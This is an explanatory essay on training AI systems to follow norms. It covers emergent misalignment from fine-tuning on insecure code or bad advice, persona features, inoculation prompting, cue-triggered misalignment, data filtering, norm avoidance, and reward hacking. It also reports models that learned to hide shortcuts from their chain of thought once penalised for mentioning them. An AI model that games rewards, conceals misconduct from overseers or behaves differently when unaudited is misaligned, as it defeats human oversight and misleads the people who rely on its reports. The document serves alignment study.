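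The law can be wrong as a lower bound if it requires something evil. Past laws upheld slavery and racial discrimination, and a system that learned from the courts of the time would have learned to enforce those laws. Kolt and colleagues say a well-aligned system should refuse to follow them. They find other cases harder, such as a lawful tax that mainly harms a minority with little political power. A system that picks which laws to obey could undermine the equal application of law, but one that obeys every law could do serious harm on a large scale.

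International human rights are one proposed standard for overriding domestic law. They would cover the worst cases and have broader support than one company's values. But human rights also use open-textured terms, and somebody would have to decide when a violation is clear enough to justify disobeying domestic law.

### Whose law applies

Laws also differ from place to place. In New York, a person may record a phone call if one participant agrees, but in California everyone on a confidential call must agree. An assistant that records a call between the two states needs both people's locations. The developer and the servers may be in other jurisdictions. Kolt and colleagues propose using location data, contracts and separate databases for each jurisdiction, and testing whether systems choose the right law.

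An assistant could often follow the strictest law that might apply, which here means asking everyone. This fails if one country requires a company to hand over data that another country forbids it to disclose. Following the strictest law would also give the strictest country influence over people elsewhere. Nay's data came only from US courts, so even a perfect score would not show that a model understood an adviser's duties in another country.

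Some legal concepts are hard to apply to a machine, such as the intent that many offences require. If an AI agent writes a false advertisement, a court could ask what the company that used it knew, but it is less clear what it would mean for the agent to intend fraud. Designers may have to replace intent with something they can test, such as whether the agent had information that contradicted the advertisement.

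### Predicting a judge

Nay's test measured whether a model could predict a court's judgment. An honest adviser needs this ability, but a dishonest one can use it to find profitable schemes that a court is unlikely to rule against. Improving a model's predictions could therefore make it better at avoiding liability without making it more law-abiding.

Training an agent with court judgments as rewards would connect prediction to conduct, as Nay intends, but the agent might still learn to avoid only what courts notice and punish. Kolt and colleagues draw on Hart's distinction between people who merely want to avoid sanctions and those who take the "internal point of view", accepting a rule as a standard for their own behaviour. They suggest designing AI systems to adopt something like this view and to follow a law's purpose as well as its wording.

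Researchers can't infer such an attitude from a model's answers to legal questions, but they can look for differences in its conduct. They could give a trading agent the same inside tip twice, once when it has reason to expect an audit and once when it has reason to expect none. If it trades on the tip only when it expects no audit, it has learned to avoid getting caught.

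## What models learn from forbidden conduct and from penalties for it

Examples of forbidden conduct can teach a language model to recognise a violation or to commit one. Fine-tuning raises the probability of a target text given the text before it, so the lesson depends on which part of an example is the target. Suppose a developer has a program that leaves a customer database open to intruders:

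| Text the model receives | Text it learns to write | What it gets better at |
|---|---|---|
| the program and the question "Is this safe?" | "No, anyone can read the database" | recognising the flaw |
| a customer's request for a program | the program, with its flaw | committing the violation |

The Wikipedia classifiers can output only a label, so training them on vandalism can't make them vandalise an article. But a language model that writes code and gives advice can imitate the conduct in its training examples, and it sometimes does much worse things than the examples show.

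### Insecure code without a warning

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The user hadn't asked for the flaw, and the answer didn't mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. Some answers suggested violence, praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this spread from a narrow task to general misconduct "emergent misalignment".

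A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of the answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

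*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls. One used secure code, and the other used insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose, such as a security course. Neither control produced the same broad misalignment.

"Write insecure code" and "harm the user" both fit all 6,000 examples, just as a motor rule and a noise rule both fitted all five verdicts in the park example. With the educational request, only the first still fits, because an assistant that supplies flawed code for a security course is doing what the user wants.

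### Replications with bad advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Wrong answers in every field produced more misalignment than insecure code did, while correct answers produced none. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank.

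Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. This may be partly because the obvious errors led models to give more absurd answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much as the ordinary version.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, without giving the model any bad answers to copy. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in four fields, and it became misaligned in many of them. A reward contains far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

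The effect was weaker in more realistic settings. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or fine-tuning had made it slightly incoherent. Learning to cheat on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 data sets and measured eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination. They left out questions from the field of the training data because a model trained on bad medical advice, for example, will naturally give more of it, and they did not count that as emergent misalignment. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no emergent misalignment.

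Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often differed in which behaviours had become more common, so the overall rate alone is a poor guide to what a model has learned. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The evidence that an educational request prevents misalignment is weaker. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model on each version of the code. After training on the version without warnings, 1.8 to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational version. The purpose of the request measurably affected the first step of training, but the educational version did not lead to fewer misaligned answers, as had been expected.

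### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The main explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already learned in pretraining. In this first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people. If an assistant in the fine-tuning text keeps giving users harmful code, the model can predict that text more easily by treating the assistant as a malicious character, who would also give harmful answers to other questions.

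Wang and colleagues looked for such a character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them less misaligned.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

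Nadaf removed a small set of persona-related directions from a model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are strong evidence that the directions matter to misalignment in that model, but removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

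Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when the examples contain no forbidden conduct. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and this caused some misalignment. Fine-tuning it to express popular tastes did not. The examples are harmless, so the model can't have generalised from harm in them. It may have learned that it was playing somebody other than a conventional assistant.

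Another explanation, which *Follow the Gradient* attributes to some researchers, is that models learn general misalignment because it is a more stable solution than misalignment in one field and fits the training data better. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that separately trained models develop similar internal directions, but that this doesn't show whether the same components produce the behaviour. Domingues and colleagues regard the cause as unsettled because each account rests on different models, data and training methods.

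### Asking for the bad behaviour

If the problem comes from what the examples imply about the assistant, changing that implication should help. Tan and colleagues do this with a method they call inoculation prompting. To each training example, they add an instruction that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour, and they leave the instruction out when they test the model.

In one demonstration, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues then used "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three data sets that cause emergent misalignment. Misalignment fell sharply in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow task. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned writing code but not the code's flaws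 had no such effect.

The instruction probably works by making the bad example less surprising to the model. The training loss for a piece of text with probability p is −ln p. Suppose a flawed line of code has a probability of 1% after an ordinary request and 60% after a request for flawed code. The loss is 4.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so training with the request for flawed code should change the model's general behaviour less.

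Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on four other problems:

| Training examples | Instruction during training | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes the visible test but fails others | write code that works only on that test | less cheating, more correct code |
| Restaurant reviews that mention ambience and always have high ratings | give such reviews higher ratings | most of the lost accuracy recovered |
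| Maths replies that agree with users who are always right | assume that the user is right | less agreement with users who are wrong |
| Toxic but persuasive forum replies | write a mean reply | less harassment |

The restaurant reviews and the park wardens' verdicts share a fault, which is that two features always occur together. The instruction tells the model which feature to discount, so it partly replaces near misses. But the developer has to know about the faulty feature in advance, just as Bench-Capon and his successors had to know the conditions for the benefit.

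Instructions that made the model show more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculation, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. The prediction failed in a fifth test because none of the instructions made the original model cheat. Wording also mattered. In the maths task, changing "behave as if" to "respond as if" made one instruction much less effective.

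### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Models can still misbehave in certain situations after inoculation. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models with questions that resembled their training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

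Training on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar effect. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code in its training data.

Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment after 10,000 harmless examples when the question contained a cue related to code. The results are compatible because Wang and colleagues' standard questions contained no such cue.

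Training GPT-4.1 on the educational version of the code also caused misalignment when the test questions repeated cues from the training requests. After inoculation, an instruction similar in form to the original could bring the misconduct back even if it meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers with written reasoning, generally reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

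The developer wants harming users to be forbidden under all conditions, written F(harm users) in deontic logic. Training may teach the model something closer to F(harm users | no cue from the training data), a prohibition that applies when no such cue is present. A test can distinguish the two only if it includes these cues, and the developer may not know which features of the data have become cues.

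### Tagging and rewriting harmful text

Developers can also label harmful material during pretraining. In one method, they put a tag before each passage to mark it as good or bad, and later ask the model for text that would follow the good tag. Tan and colleagues cite Korbak and colleagues (2023) and Maini and colleagues (2025) as evidence that adding descriptions during pretraining can improve alignment.

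Suppose 300 of 1,000 forum replies are insulting, and a program tags replies correctly 95% of the time:

| | Tagged good | Tagged bad |
|---|---|---|
| Polite replies | 665 | 35 |
| Insulting replies | 15 | 285 |

A model that reproduced the untagged data would write insults 30% of the time. With tags, the rate would be about 2% after the good tag (15 of 680) and 89% after the bad one (285 of 320). Deleting every reply tagged bad would also reduce the rate to about 2%, but the model would have only 15 insults to learn from, so it would be less able to write insults and probably less able to recognise them.

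Rewriting a passage can explain why the conduct is wrong, whereas a tag only labels it as wrong. For example, a post that mocks a disabled colleague could become an account of workplace bullying that quotes the post and describes the harm it did. Tan and colleagues mention a study by Azarbal and colleagues (2025) in which removing explanatory context from training data made a model cheat more. But whoever rewrites the passage chooses the explanation and may get it wrong. The results on educational requests also suggest that the added context could become a cue.

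### Leaving the material out

Filtering removes forbidden material before training, which avoids the problem of framing. Its effect depends on whether the danger comes from what the model knows or from how it behaves.

Vetter and colleagues traced the persona features to stories about villains, but that doesn't show that a model trained without those stories would be safer. Removing them all would also remove much of literature and history, and a model must learn something about deception to recognise a fraud. Similarly, in the Wikipedia experiments, a network that stopped receiving racist edits could lose the ability to recognise them.

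Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in an informal research update that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. If that holds for other models, penalties applied late in training may do little to change what a model has already learned from examples.

The case for filtering is stronger when the danger comes from what a model knows. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Moonshot had good reason to limit what the model could do,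 because it planned to publish the weights, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further, which can weaken its refusals.

However, the previous model had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The score would have risen by 57.5 points without filtering, and filtering prevented only 9.5 points of that rise, or about a sixth. Moonshot wanted to preserve general programming skill, and a model that understands programs well can probably find many of their flaws without having read about attacks.

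Filtering also removes material that defenders could use, since they look for the same flaws as attackers. It can leave a model unable to carry out an attack, but it doesn't teach the model that attacks are forbidden. If the model later learns how to attack from documents it reads while working, it will still need that norm.

Filtering therefore suits material that is dangerous mainly because it contains rare technical knowledge. For insults, fraud and other common wrongs, labelled examples seem more useful, because the model will encounter such conduct in use and must recognise it.

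### Bringing about an exception

Developers can also penalise forbidden conduct. But if a norm has exceptions, a learner may be able to escape the penalty by creating the conditions for an exception. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, which he observed while testing his own reinforcement-learning agent. As a human example, he cites some people who adopted dogs during the Covid lockdowns partly because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

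He also describes a version of the game Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when an orange ghost is next to the player. Eating ghosts still earns points, so a learner that maximises its reward has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

Alcaraz distinguishes violating a norm from defeating it. An agent violates a norm if it does what the norm forbids and no exception applies. The norm is defeated if an exception applies. Alcaraz accepts forbidden-looking conduct after a defeat in two situations:

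- Something outside the agent's control caused the exception, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent caused the exception while pursuing another legitimate goal that it could not have reached otherwise.

His formal definition seems to require both conditions, but one of his test cases meets only the first and still counts as correct behaviour. Either condition must therefore be enough.

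Another test case concerns an automatic tram that may exceed the speed limit only if it is late. By waiting at a stop, it can pick up more passengers and also acquire permission to speed. Suppose its options have these rewards:

| Plan | Speeds without an exception | Speeds after causing its own delay | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on time, then speed | yes | no | 10 |
| Wait, then speed | no | yes | 12 |
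| Leave on time and obey the limit | no | no | 8 |

A larger penalty for violations would not help, because waiting and then speeding violates nothing. Alcaraz's basic remedy, Lex, keeps a separate estimate for each of the last three columns and compares plans on them from left to right. It rules out the first plan because of the violation and the second because the tram caused its own delay. It uses reward only to choose between plans that tie on the first two measures, so no number of extra passengers can make up for norm avoidance.

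To apply this remedy, the agent has to determine whether it caused the exception. Alcaraz holds an agent responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. The tram is therefore responsible for a delay if it could have left on time, but not if a broken signal held it up.

He tested Lex and two extensions on six small cases. Lex-C also looks for a compliant route to the goal when something other than the agent caused the exception. For example, a car takes a detour around a blocked road even though it is allowed to drive on the pavement when the road is blocked. Lex-O also lets an agent benefit from an exception that it caused for a good reason. In one case, a smart energy system may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its ideal amount from a shared pool. If it gave some of that energy to neighbours, Lex-O lets it buy more.

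Lex behaved correctly in four of the six cases, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. An agent that only maximised reward was correct in one, but it is a weak comparison because it violated the norm in three. A better comparison would be an agent that minimises violations before it maximises reward, since it would obey the norms and still be free to avoid them.

The cases are simple diagrams in which the result of every action is certain, so the tests mainly confirm that the ordering works as designed. Lex-C and Lex-O also need someone to specify the agent's goals. None of the methods covers cooperating agents, such as two trams that delay each other so that both may speed. Alcaraz leaves this problem to future work.

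### Penalising the act or its description

Developers often penalise reward hacking, which is using a shortcut to earn reward without doing the task properly. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that shortcuts learned in flawed training tasks can carry over to new tasks and to other models. A penalty can discourage these shortcuts only if it depends on what the model did.

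In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the company's account, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any released model.

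During training, the frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of the solutions that indicated shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have concluded that it was cheating much less.

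In a similar run without this access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though it comes from a single small experiment.

The incentives are easy to see in an example. Suppose proper work earns a reward of 6, a shortcut earns 10, and the penalty is 8:

| Conduct | Reward if the penalty is for the act | Reward if the penalty is for mentioning it |
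|---|---|---|
| Does the work properly | 6 | 6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 2 | 2 |
| Takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it | 2 | 10 |

Penalizing a model for taking shortcuts makes proper work its best choice, but penalizing it for describing them makes it better off taking them silently, however large the penalty. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned more reward.

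To penalise the act, the developer needs evidence other than the model's own description. Wichers and colleagues ran each programming solution on two tests the model had not seen. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed the others, whatever the model had written about it. Many other tasks have no such test, so the model's reasoning may be the best evidence of what it did. Google gave the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

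Anthropic has made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of the training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exposed the model's reasoning to the system that assigned rewards. Redwood Research counts at least two such incidents at the company.

A model may learn to leave misconduct out of its reasoning even when the grader sees only its final answer. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments on simple tasks in which the penalty applied only to the final answer. When the researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated, it also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning.
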